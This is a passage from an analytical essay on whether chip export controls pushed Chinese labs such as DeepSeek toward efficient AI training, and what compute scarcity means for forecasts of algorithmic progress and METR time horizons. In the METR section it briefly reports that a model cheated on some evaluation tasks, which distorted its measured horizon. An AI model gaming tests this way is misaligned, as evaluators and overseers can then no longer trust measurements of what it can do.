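The last method is the most plausible response to the export controls. V3's experts are spread across many machines, so its chips would otherwise have spent about as much time exchanging data as calculating. DeepSeek's engineers wrote a schedule, called DualPipe, in which a chip calculates for one batch of text while it sends and receives data for another. They also reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to handle this traffic and limited each token to experts on at most four machines.

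In a 2025 paper about the hardware, DeepSeek's engineers attributed the H800's slower links to the export rules and explained how they had designed around the slower speeds. For example, during training they avoided splitting single layers across chips, a common technique that needs fast links. This is the same kind of evidence as Daesung's remark about magnet prices. The work came after the restriction, addressed the link speed that the restriction had reduced, and would have been less useful on H100s.

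Overlapping calculation with communication would still have been useful on H100s, because the networks between machines are slow compared with the chips on any large cluster. American developers also try to do it. But much of DeepSeek's gain came from recovering performance that an H100 would have provided anyway. Of the four, this is the clearest case of induced innovation, but it also did the most to cancel out a handicap, so it's harder to argue that it left DeepSeek better off than if the H100 had been on sale.

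### What the $5.6 million covered

DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million H800-hours, or just under two months on a cluster of 2,048 chips. It put the cost at $5.6 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. That figure covers pretraining, further training to handle long texts, and post-training.

DeepSeek said that the figure excludes earlier research and trial runs on designs, algorithms and data. It also leaves out salaries, and it is based on an assumed rental price for the chips rather than what DeepSeek paid for its hardware. At $30,000 each, 2,048 chips would cost $61 million. DeepSeek later put R1's additional training at about $294,000, but that excludes the cost of V3, the model R1 was built on.

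These omissions matter for the argument about scarcity because, if a laboratory runs many experiments to find a recipe that trains cheaply, the cost of the final run shows how good the recipe is but not how much compute the laboratory used to find it. DeepSeek had resources for such a search. RAND notes that it had a cluster of 10,000 A100s, acquired before the controls.

V3's final run was efficient, but perhaps not much more so than the trend would predict. RAND uses an estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result about every eight months. At that rate, the compute needed would have fallen about sixfold in the 21 months between the releases of GPT-4 and V3. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, roughly six times as many as V3.

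This is a rough check. V3 was better than the original GPT-4, which would put DeepSeek ahead of the trend. But OpenAI finished training GPT-4 months before releasing it, so the industry had more than 21 months to improve. Neither correction is large enough to make V3 a break from the trend.

### Brookings and RAND on DeepSeek

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) makes the case for induced innovation. It argues that American companies with plenty of chips have less reason to use them carefully, while Chinese engineers, who couldn't simply add more of the best hardware, put their effort into efficient training. It concludes that "scarcity fosters innovation" and warns that China will one day have both efficient algorithms and advanced chips of its own.

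RAND replied a week later that American companies also look for efficiency, because every team works within a fixed compute budget, and that these companies had released small, cheap models before V3. RAND also argued that a shortage limits experiments and the scale at which a company can use what it discovers. It added that the controls had hardly begun to work, since DeepSeek had bought A100s before the rules took effect and H800s while they were still legal.

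The first part is persuasive. Greg Brockman's account of the arguments over compute at OpenAI suggests that the company still economizes. But this rebuts only the claim that American laboratories have no incentive to be efficient. Brookings's argument requires only that Chinese laboratories have a stronger incentive, and they can be working harder on efficiency even if American laboratories are working on it too.

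RAND supports the second part by arguing that if less compute led to better innovation, startups with little compute would lead the field. But small startups also lack money and staff, and a shortage could make a laboratory focus on efficiency without making it the leader. The point about experiments is stronger, because a chip shortage makes a chip-saving method harder to find as well as more valuable. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, called the embargo on high-end chips his company's main constraint, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the embargo helped the company.

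The third part weakens Brookings' example the most. If DeepSeek was not yet very short of chips in 2024, the shortage can't explain much of what it invented. RAND argues that if the controls had worked from the start, DeepSeek would have had to use H20s. V3's two-month training run would then have taken more than a year on the same number of chips, assuming arithmetic speed was the limit.

But the same point also weakens DeepSeek as evidence for RAND's view. A company that had not yet felt the full shortage can't show that the shortage would have held it back. And inventors respond to shortages they expect, as British machine makers did during the American Civil War. By the time DeepSeek trained V3, it had known for about a year that it couldn't buy any more H800s.

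### Evidence with a comparison group

One company's history can't settle whether scarcity breeds efficiency. A better test would compare what Chinese and American researchers worked on before and after the export controls of October 2022, and Jin and colleagues come closest to doing this. They searched the titles and abstracts of AI preprints from 2022 to 2025 for six kinds of efficiency work: smaller models, efficient fine-tuning, faster answering, more efficient training, lower memory use, and running models on phones and other small devices. They subtracted the American count from the Chinese count in each quarter and found that the difference rose from its level just before the controls, as induced innovation would predict.

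Because these are counts and not shares of all AI papers, they would also rise if Chinese AI research as a whole simply grew faster. Suppose each country publishes 1,000 AI papers a quarter, of which 10% are about efficiency. If China's total doubles and the American total rises by 20%, the gap in efficiency papers goes from 0 to 80, even though efficiency's share is still 10% in both countries. Chinese AI research did grow very quickly in these years, and Jin and colleagues themselves describe China as the world leader in the number of AI publications.

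The categories are also broad. A method for running a small network on a phone counts as much as a method for training a large model on fewer chips, though phones had limited memory long before the export controls. To isolate the effect of the controls, researchers would have to show that work on training efficiency grew faster as a share of AI research in China than in America, and faster than Chinese work on topics that use little compute.

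Jin and colleagues also counted how often programmers forked public software projects, meaning copied them to use or modify, in the weeks around four American policy events. Forks of projects related to language models rose by 0.143 per project per week among programmers in China and by 0.012 among those in the United States. The researchers guessed each programmer's country from the time of day they were active. One of the four events, the CHIPS and Science Act, is mainly a subsidy law, and the weeks after another include the release of DeepSeek V3, which gave Chinese programmers a separate reason to be active. Forking also measures the adoption of existing software more than the invention of new methods.

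Jin and colleagues also cite earlier research suggesting that American restrictions led China to replace foreign technology with its own. Companies that make such replacements gain a new market, so their response is weak evidence of how the restrictions affect people who design training methods. No study yet seems to isolate the effect of the controls on AI methods.

### Other ways around the shortage

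A laboratory that can't buy the best chips has several options before it has to invent more efficient methods. Each makes the shortage milder than one would expect from the rules, and can improve Chinese models in ways that an observer might credit to efficiency research.

The simplest response to export controls is to buy early, as DeepSeek did with its A100s. Chinese companies also stockpiled high-bandwidth memory between July 2024, when reports of a coming ban appeared, and December, when the ban took effect. RAND thinks they probably bought enough to supply Chinese chip production for some time.

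Companies can also rent chips in other countries. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recounts that the Biden administration tried to limit this in January 2025 with a worldwide licensing framework, but in May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the framework. Guidance from June 2026 confirmed that the license requirement applies to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026). The requirement still did not cover renting time on someone else's chips. The rule of November 2026 requires foreign data centers that serve Chinese companies to identify their users, and adds license requirements for chip sales to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries.

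Smuggling is harder to measure. Brookings describes a robust black market in controlled chips. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that investigators suspect Megaspeed of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms from data centers in Southeast Asia.

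China's own chips were a poor replacement at first. In early 2025, RAND judged Huawei's chips uncompetitive, with performance improving only 1.2-fold from one version to the next while industry leaders were tripling theirs between generations. Despite the controls, Huawei had also obtained at least hundreds of thousands of chip dies from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips.

Nobody outside China knows exactly how scarce compute has been there. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) suggests that the controls gave Chinese owners more reason to keep their supercomputers secret, especially if they contained smuggled chips. Its database covers only 10 to 20% of China's estimated AI computing performance. Without a measure of the shortage, it's hard to say whether the research response was large or small relative to it.

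#### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the output of a stronger one. It saves compute because someone else has already developed the stronger model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to Chinese developers because they can make an expensive query to an American model once, on a hard question, and reuse the answer in training.

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs* (2026) reports on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model. They also warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs.

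An American official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. In talks in July 2026, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no commitment. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All these people have some interest in how much credit distillation gets, and the documents show only that it is common, not how much it adds.

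Distillation existed before the controls, and American developers use it on their own models. But it can make up for a shortage of chips only while a better-supplied laboratory has models to learn from. If chips ran short everywhere, there would be no such laboratory. A Chinese recovery that depended on distillation would therefore be poor evidence that the whole field could get through a shortage.

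Methods also spread from China to the United States. DeepSeek published its techniques, so laboratories with far more chips could use them. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. American laboratories are therefore a less useful comparison group, because some of their efficiency may have come from China's response to the shortage. A forecaster of worldwide progress should count those gains as a benefit of the shortage, though a comparison of the two countries would not show them.

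### The gap in late 2026

Estimates of the gap between Chinese and American models vary widely, mostly because they come from different tests. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that AI capabilities spread so quickly that performance gaps collapse within months, but the largest estimate in the table is also the most recent.

| Source | Period | Chinese models' shortfall |
|---|---|---|
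| Abiri | Thirteen months, reported in 2025 | Fell from 9% to 2% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | June 2026 | 6% |
| China Daily | October 2026 | About 3% |
| Artificial Analysis | December 2026 | 28% |

The Bloomberg figure comes from *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), which gives an average of 10 to 15% for the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned China Daily, also calls its figure the lowest on record. Neither figure could be a record on the scale Abiri quotes, so the rows don't form a single trend.

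The last row is calculated from scores on an index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. According to *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁瑞峰, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, is twelfth with 47. The same Kimi model ranked fourth on the old version of the index, which the firm revised in late October. Its rank fell because the new version has more software engineering, scientific work and difficult reasoning, and more questions that developers haven't seen.

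That pattern would make sense if Chinese developers had caught up mainly on familiar tests. Distillation can pass on selected skills without the rest of the stronger model's abilities, and a shortage of chips may hurt most on long, difficult tasks. But the new index can't separate these explanations from ordinary differences in release dates.

The gap between Chinese and leading models is easier to interpret as time than as a percentage. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts it at up to nine months. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every 131 days, models nine months behind the leader's can complete tasks about a quarter as long. That is a real disadvantage, but a small one for companies that have had worse access to chips for four years.

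The small lag is consistent with induced innovation, but also with stockpiles, rented chips, distillation and ordinary progress in algorithms. Even if there were no lag, the shortage could still have held back Chinese models. Suppose the best American model scores 100 on some test and the best Chinese one scores 90. The Chinese model might have scored 80 without the extra efficiency research that the shortage prompted, and 98 with as many chips as the Americans had. The research would then have halved the gap, but the shortage would still have lowered the Chinese score by eight points overall. Neither effect could be measured from the published results, which would include only the 90 and the 100.

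## Whether better algorithms can stand in for missing compute

A laboratory short of chips can try to compensate with better algorithms, but it needs chips to run the experiments that produce those algorithms. By contrast, when the American Civil War made cotton scarce, British engineers could design a better gin without using much of it.

### What a new algorithm costs to find

In a typical experiment, researchers change one part of the training method, train a small model with the change, and compare it with one trained without it. They repeat the comparison at several sizes, because some changes help only small models and others only large ones. The final training run uses the changes that pass these tests.

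*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and the other 90% went to training that did not directly shape a public product. Estimates for Chinese companies are similar.

Developing a new algorithm seems to take much less compute than training a frontier model. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the compute used to develop 36 pretraining improvements that went into Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. The original transformer experiments took about 4 × 10^19 operations, on one machine with eight GPUs. DeepSeek-V3's final training run took roughly 80,000 times as many. Nine of the 36 improvements took almost no compute to develop, mostly because they produce the same result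 faster, so researchers had to test only their speed.

Barnett then asked how many of these inventions would have been possible under a strict limit on compute. A cap of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of them, as would a cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress much in rival countries.

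Developing better algorithms is taking more compute, though. Excluding improvements that needed almost no operations, the compute used in experiments for each improvement grew 2.53-fold a year, while computing performance per dollar rose only about 1.3-fold. On that trend, the median improvement in 2028 would take 10^24 operations and about 1,000 H100s to develop. But researchers may be using more chips simply because they have more. Barnett expects that in a shortage they would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones earlier and look for improvements that take less compute to develop.

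The estimates cover only the experiments in the paper that introduced each idea. They leave out failed attempts, most later tests on larger models and all unpublished work at closed laboratories. If successful ideas need this little compute and experiments still take 90% of a laboratory's compute, much of it probably goes to failures and large-scale tests. Barnett also counts a minor adjustment the same as the transformer, so half the inventions may account for much less than half the progress.

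### Gains that appear only at large scale

Researchers compare the importance of inventions by their compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times less compute a new method needs to match the old one. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) estimated this gain for several well-known advances and judged whether each depends on having a lot of compute.

| Advance | What it does | Compute-equivalent gain | Mainly helps at large scale? |
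|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Processes all words of a text at once | 20 to 50 | Yes |
| Mixture of experts | Uses only part of the model for each token | 7 to 11 | Yes |
| Sparse attention | Compares each word with only some of the others | 4.8 to 7 | Yes |
| Rotary position embeddings | Encodes the order of words | 1.7 | No |
| Layer normalization | Rescales numbers inside the network | 1.67 | No |

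The largest gains all depend on scale. A laboratory with few chips could still have obtained the last two gains, which together amount to less than a factor of three.

Sanderson and colleagues also trained models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Sparse attention was clearly harmful in the smaller model, with a gain of 0.52, and nearly neutral in the larger one, at 0.96. This pattern fits their classification, but sparse attention didn't help at either size. Rotary embeddings helped both models, though the gain fell from 1.87 to 1.35, so even the advances they call independent of compute may vary in value with scale. We can't infer much about the largest models from two small ones.

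Earlier researchers had estimated that pretraining algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed well-known improvements from a small transformer and could account for a gain of less than tenfold. The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying their separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold gain over an older type of network, but the combined gain was only 7.9-fold.

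Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing progress by comparing methods at different scales. The LSTM, the standard network design before the transformer, needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. They extended the scaling curves to the compute budgets of typical notable models in 2023 and got a total gain of about 3,360-fold. The move to transformers and the Chinchilla law's better balance between model size and data supplied 88% of that gain, measured on a logarithmic scale because gains multiply. At a tiny budget of 10^16 operations, the total gain may be only about 20-fold.

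Part of what forecasters call algorithmic progress came from growing compute. By these estimates, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from about 77-fold at 2017 compute budgets to more than 350-fold at 2023 budgets, and much of that increase required no new idea. If compute had stopped growing in 2017, the advantage would have stayed at about 77-fold. A shortage would also make the next such design harder to recognize, since it might look unremarkable, or even worse than existing methods, in the small experiments researchers could still run.

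The evidence for this is a long extrapolation from models with at most 29 million parameters, so a small error in the slope of the LSTM curve would change the 2023 figure a lot. The study also leaves out reinforcement learning and experiments on better data. Even so, the general conclusion is probably right, because the gap between a gain of 20 times and one of thousands of times is so large.

Cunningham and colleagues show what an extreme version would imply. Write T for training compute and A for the quality of algorithms, and suppose capability is

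min(A, T) × T

Better algorithms then help only until A reaches T. With T fixed at 10, capability stops at 100, however good the algorithms get.

The best defense of induced innovation is that researchers may have developed algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected compute to keep growing. Under a lasting shortage, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that suit small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Cunningham and colleagues, who make this argument, call this shift a kind of directed technical change. The record since 2012 can't show whether they're right, because compute grew and large runs got cheaper throughout.

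### Whether more researchers can replace experiments

A lab short of chips might also rely more on its researchers. With more time to think about each experiment, they could choose better ones and learn more from small models. How well this works depends on the elasticity of substitution between research compute and labor. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tried to measure it using 27 firm-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

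They assumed that each firm chooses the cheapest mix of compute and staff for the research it wants to do. Write K for research compute, H for the number of staff, w for the wage and r for the price of compute. The cheapest mix then satisfies

ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/r)

If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, the firm uses σ% more compute per researcher. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over these years, and laboratories greatly increased their compute per researcher. This version gives σ = 2.58, which makes compute and labor strong substitutes.

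The other version counts experiments instead of operations. If researchers need to test ideas on models close in size to the largest ones, the cost of an experiment depends on their size. If the price of compute halves while the largest training run grows eightfold, an experiment at 1% of the largest run's size costs four times as much as before. Whitfill and Wu therefore added training compute to the equation, and their estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements. With σ at zero, extra researchers don't speed up progress unless they can also run more experiments.

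The two versions differ because the price of compute fell relative to wages while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. Laboratories used far more compute per researcher, as they would if compute and researchers were substitutes. But if staff could easily replace experiments, laboratories would have responded to the higher price of experiments by relying much more on staff, and they did not.

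Neither estimate is reliable. When Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated compute prices, the 2.58 fell to 0.89, which changes the result from substitutes to complements. The −0.10 is unreliable because they had no yearly figures for research compute and set it at one third of training compute for every firm and year. This means the number of near-frontier experiments a firm could run never changes in their data, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The one-third figure is also hard to reconcile with the estimate that 90% of OpenAI's compute went to experiments, though the two may define training differently.

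Cunningham and colleagues suggest a better test, which is to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute and see how much progress each team makes. That would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Why the time horizon follows compute

In the model that Whitfill and colleagues used to forecast METR's time horizon, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to the growth rate of compute.

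Write g for a growth rate, with a subscript for the quantity that grows. As before, Y is the horizon, C is training compute, E is experimental compute and A is the algorithmic multiplier. If a 1% increase in effective compute raises the horizon by γ percent, then

g_Y = γ × (g_C + g_A)

Dividing the model's equation for algorithmic progress by A gives the growth rate of algorithms:

g_A ∝ E^λ / A^β

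For this rate to stay constant, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow equally fast, so λ × g_E = β × g_A. Algorithms therefore grow at λ/β times the rate of experimental compute. If experimental and training compute both grow at rate g, then

g_Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

The horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which in this model means γ was constant. If γ stays constant, halving compute's growth rate also halves the horizon's.

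Whitfill and colleagues checked whether γ is constant using two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, developers used nearly the same methods but different amounts of compute. The time horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, with some leveling off at the highest amounts of compute. They estimate that γ is 0.454, so doubling effective compute lengthens the horizon by about 37%. They also infer that algorithms improved about 3.5-fold a year, with a range of roughly 2-fold to 37-fold.

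#### An example

Suppose a laboratory's compute grows 4-fold a year and its algorithms improve 3.5-fold, so its effective compute grows 14-fold. If a chip shortage cut compute growth to 2-fold, algorithms would have to improve 7-fold a year to keep effective compute growing at the same rate.

In the model, algorithmic progress slows along with compute growth rather than making up for the shortfall. If compute grows twofold a year instead of fourfold, it doubles once a year instead of twice, so its growth rate halves. The rate of algorithmic progress also halves, from 1.8 doublings a year to 0.9, which is about a 1.9-fold improvement each year.

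| Growth per year | Before the shortage | Needed to stay on trend | In the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 4-fold | 2-fold | 2-fold |
| Algorithms | 3.5-fold | 7-fold | 1.9-fold |
| Effective compute | 14-fold | 14-fold | 3.7-fold |
| Time horizon, with γ = 0.454 | 3.3-fold | 3.3-fold | 1.8-fold |

Induced innovation would have to close the gap between 1.9 and 7. Measured in doublings, algorithms would have to improve about three times as fast as the model predicts, and more than 1.5 times as fast as they did before the shortage.

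Hiring would not close much of that gap. Whitfill and colleagues tried a version in which researchers and experimental compute both improve algorithms, with σ equal to 1. They used weights estimated for OpenAI and assumed that staff grows 1.6-fold a year. In this version, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. With those weights, the laboratory in the example would have to grow its staff almost sevenfold every year to stay on trend.

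### The forecast and METR's measurements

In Whitfill and colleagues' forecast, slower compute growth delays AI's ability to complete one-month tasks at 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033, but delays one-week tasks by only about two years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them comes after the slowdown begins in about 2028. If γ falls as compute grows, as the leveling off within model families might suggest, the delay for one-week tasks is seven years instead of two.

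Progress since then has been faster than the old trend. In January 2026, when the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, Cotra guessed that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The trend since 2019 implied slightly less than 20. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a range from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November, Kinniment and colleagues found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

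At METR's recent pace of one doubling every 131 days, a 12-hour horizon in February 2026 would grow to a working month, about 167 hours, around the middle of 2027. A starting horizon of 5.3 hours would reach that length in late 2027. Both dates come before the forecast slowdown in compute, so the delay from 2029 to 2033 may never happen. The model would still predict delays for longer tasks.

METR's exact time horizons are more uncertain than their rate of growth. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. It also reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks when METR tested it in June 2026. The model's horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR considered neither figure robust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*,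 reanalyzed the data to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the completion times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. At the recent pace, a change that large would shift the date of a milestone by about five months.

The faster pace is a problem for the model. Whitfill and colleagues started from a doubling time of seven months, and 131 days is just over four months. If the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, compute growth should have risen from about 4-fold a year to about 9-fold. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, though a leading laboratory could have expanded faster. The arrival of reasoning models is a more likely explanation. Whitfill and colleagues' model can't produce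 such a sudden advance, because in it algorithms improve smoothly as experiments accumulate.

A compute slowdown could still slow progress, since reinforcement learning used a lot of compute and developers introduced it while their supply was growing. But the proportional rule has already failed to predict one large change in the horizon's growth, so the forecast delays are better read as estimates that assume no other such advance.

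### AI systems as extra researchers

Whitfill and colleagues' main model also leaves out AI systems speeding up research by doing some of the work, an important omission because they already do a lot of it. In the model, only experimental compute improves algorithms. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Newsroom America describes a heavily redacted METR study suggesting that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic.

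If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress after the shortage in the example, algorithms would improve 3.5-fold a year instead of 1.9-fold. Effective compute would then grow 7-fold a year instead of 3.7-fold, which is still half the original 14-fold.

AI research labor would be more powerful if better AI found better algorithms, which in turn improved the AI. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that an extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research productivity by about 15% for this loop to keep accelerating without any growth in chips or human staff. The index combines many tests into a single score of AI capability.

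Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each one-point rise in a model's score actually raises productivity by 9%. They base this on reports from engineers at Anthropic that Claude made them four times as productive, over a period in which its score rose by 16 points. A 9% gain per point compounds to about fourfold over 16 points. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also think the effect per point is growing, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

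Below the threshold, the loop speeds up progress, but progress still depends on compute. At 9% against a threshold of 15%, each improvement in algorithms leads to another 0.6 times as large, then one 0.36 times as large, and so on, for a total of 2.5 times the original. If slower compute growth halves the original improvement, the total halves too, so the loop also multiplies the loss from a compute shortage by 2.5.

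Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, is somewhat more optimistic. In this model, self-sustaining acceleration requires AI to become able to do more research tasks and each chip to do more research on the tasks AI can already do. Without efficiency gains, a fixed number of chips has to cover more work, and if AI doesn't take on new tasks, the ones left to humans limit overall progress. Tadepalli scores both kinds of progress, with a value above 1 being fast enough for the acceleration. The range of tasks scores 3.45 and efficiency only 1.07.

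Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. That share is not the probability that both hold, because the simulations sample from uncertain and partly outdated estimates. Efficiency was the weaker condition in 80% of the simulations. Tadepalli deliberately left shortages of compute for training and experiments out of the model. It can therefore show whether AI could replace human researchers, but not whether the AI would have enough compute to run its experiments.

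#### Davidson's case against a hard limit

Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) starts with the standard objection that compute limits algorithmic progress. If compute and labor matter equally and the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is about 0.7, as one study found for labor and capital in American manufacturing, even unlimited AI researchers could speed up algorithmic progress only sixfold on a fixed number of chips. Davidson finds any ceiling below tenfold implausible, because so many researchers could design far better experiments, stop bad ones early and optimize every part of the system. Estimates from factories also cover only small changes in the number of workers, not smarter or faster workers.

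Davidson also argues that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on such models. A skeptic can reply that only experiments close to the size of the largest models matter. Davidson answers that algorithmic progress didn't slow down over the previous ten years, even though the world could run fewer of these experiments because training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI chips.

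That is a good argument against the strictest form of the limit, and against taking Whitfill and Wu's −0.10 at face value. It is weaker if Gundlach and colleagues are right, because larger training runs would then have raised measured algorithmic progress even if researchers were finding fewer new ideas. Total compute for experiments also grew during those ten years, so the period doesn't show what happens when that growth stops.

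Davidson defines a software intelligence explosion as effective training compute growing at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware, and puts the chance of one at 10 to 40%. Keeping progress on trend through a shortage requires much less algorithmic progress. In the example, algorithms have to improve a little over one and a half times as fast as before, well below even the sixfold ceiling. If σ is around 0.7, enough AI researchers could sustain that pace for a time, though ideas would keep getting harder to find. If σ is close to zero, they could hardly help.

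There is some direct evidence that AI agents doing research run out of easy gains quickly. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly leveled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while spending on human labor kept producing gains for longer. In METR's November tests, AI systems also had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Choosing which experiments to run takes similar judgment, which matters most when chips are scarce.

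AI systems that do research also run on chips, so a shortage makes their labor more expensive along with the experiments they propose, while a human researcher's salary stays the same. If AI labor does help laboratories keep making progress during a chip shortage, it will probably be because the systems had already become good enough to be worth the chips they use, not because the shortage led anyone to invent them.

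## What the mechanism allows a forecaster to assume about trends

Some forecasters extend AI trends past the limits of today's methods because they have a theory of why new methods should appear, while others rely on how long the trend has already lasted.

### Kurzweil's succession of technologies

In *celebrating*, an online collection of his essays, the inventor Ray Kurzweil presents the mathematics of what he calls the law of accelerating returns. Under this law, each technology follows an S-curve. As one technology levels off, researchers come under pressure to find the next, and the overall measure keeps growing exponentially. His main evidence is that the amount of calculation a dollar buys grew for a century while engineers moved from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits.

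Kurzweil's law is a form of induced innovation that takes the last two premises for granted. A failing technology gives people a reason to look for another, but doesn't ensure that they find one in time. The five technologies are also a selected sample, because Kurzweil started from a measure that had kept growing.

The transistor is a good test of Hicks's account. Bell Labs built the first one in 1947 because it wanted to replace the bulky, unreliable vacuum tubes and relays in the telephone network. Wartime work on purifying semiconductors for radar had made this possible. Bell Labs was responding to the weaknesses of tubes, as Hicks would have expected, but the transistor existed before computer makers, who were still using tubes in the 1950s, had reached the limits of the old technology.

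Kurzweil doesn't promise a constant slope either. He estimates that the amount of computation a dollar buys doubled every three years in the early twentieth century and every year by its end. In the deep-learning era it has grown about 1.4-fold a year, doubling about every two years. Over 20 years, doubling every year gives a millionfold improvement, while doubling every two years gives only a thousandfold. Computing kept getting cheaper, but a forecaster who extended the slope of 2000 would have been badly wrong.

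### Predicting from the age of a trend

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander says he thinks the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand what produces it. For forecasters who don't, he recommends Lindy's law, under which they can expect a trend to last about as long again as it has so far, without assuming any mechanism.

To see where his numbers come from, suppose we come across a trend at a random moment in its life. The fraction of its life that has passed, u, is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If the trend is seven years old, its total life is 7/u years. It ends within the next two years if 7/u is less than 9, which means that u is greater than 7/9. The chance of that is

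1 − 7/9 = 2/9, or about 22%

By the same reasoning, the trend has an even chance of lasting at least seven more years. The calculation uses no information about AI, so it would give the same answer for anything else that had lasted as long.

Alexander counts the seven years from 2019, a starting point he calls somewhat arbitrary. Other starting points give very different answers.

| Trend | Approximate age in 2026 | Chance it ends within two years |
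|---|---|---|
| Rapid growth of training compute | 16 years | 11% |
| Scaling of large language models | 7 years | 22% |
| Faster growth of the time horizon, since 2023 | 3 years | 40% |
| Progress from reasoning models | 2 years | 50% |

Lindy's law estimates how much longer a trend will last from how long it has already lasted. A forecaster who thinks new drivers will keep replacing old ones will use the age of the whole trend, and a skeptic will use the age of the latest driver. The law gives no way to choose between these ages, so their disagreement about replacements becomes a disagreement about when the trend began. A trend can also end by speeding up. METR (2026) found a faster pace for models since 2023 than for the whole record, so the older trend may already have ended this way.

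The random-moment assumption also fails when forecasters know something about the limits ahead. They have estimates of how much text exists and how many chips factories can make. Alexander answers that people who predict a flattening tend to do so too early. Energy forecasters kept expecting the growth of solar power to level off, and United Nations demographers kept expecting falling birthrates to stabilize. These are fair warnings, but his list leaves out trends that people extended for too long.

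*New Paradigms Won't Save You* applies the same rule to the next invention as important as the transformer. Because the transformer was nine years old, the rule gives a 25% chance of a successor within three years and a 50% chance within nine. If the scaling of language models, at seven years old, also follows the rule, and the two dates are independent, the chance that the successor comes before scaling stops working is about 46%.

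Alexander expects a faster arrival, partly because the field has many more researchers than before. He also thinks laboratories won't risk a new approach while the present one still works, but will quickly try the alternatives once it stops. If so, the two dates are not independent, and induced innovation is a reason to think a short delay is more likely than Lindy's law implies. How much more likely depends on whether any of those alternatives works.

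### Extrapolating each input and checking its limits

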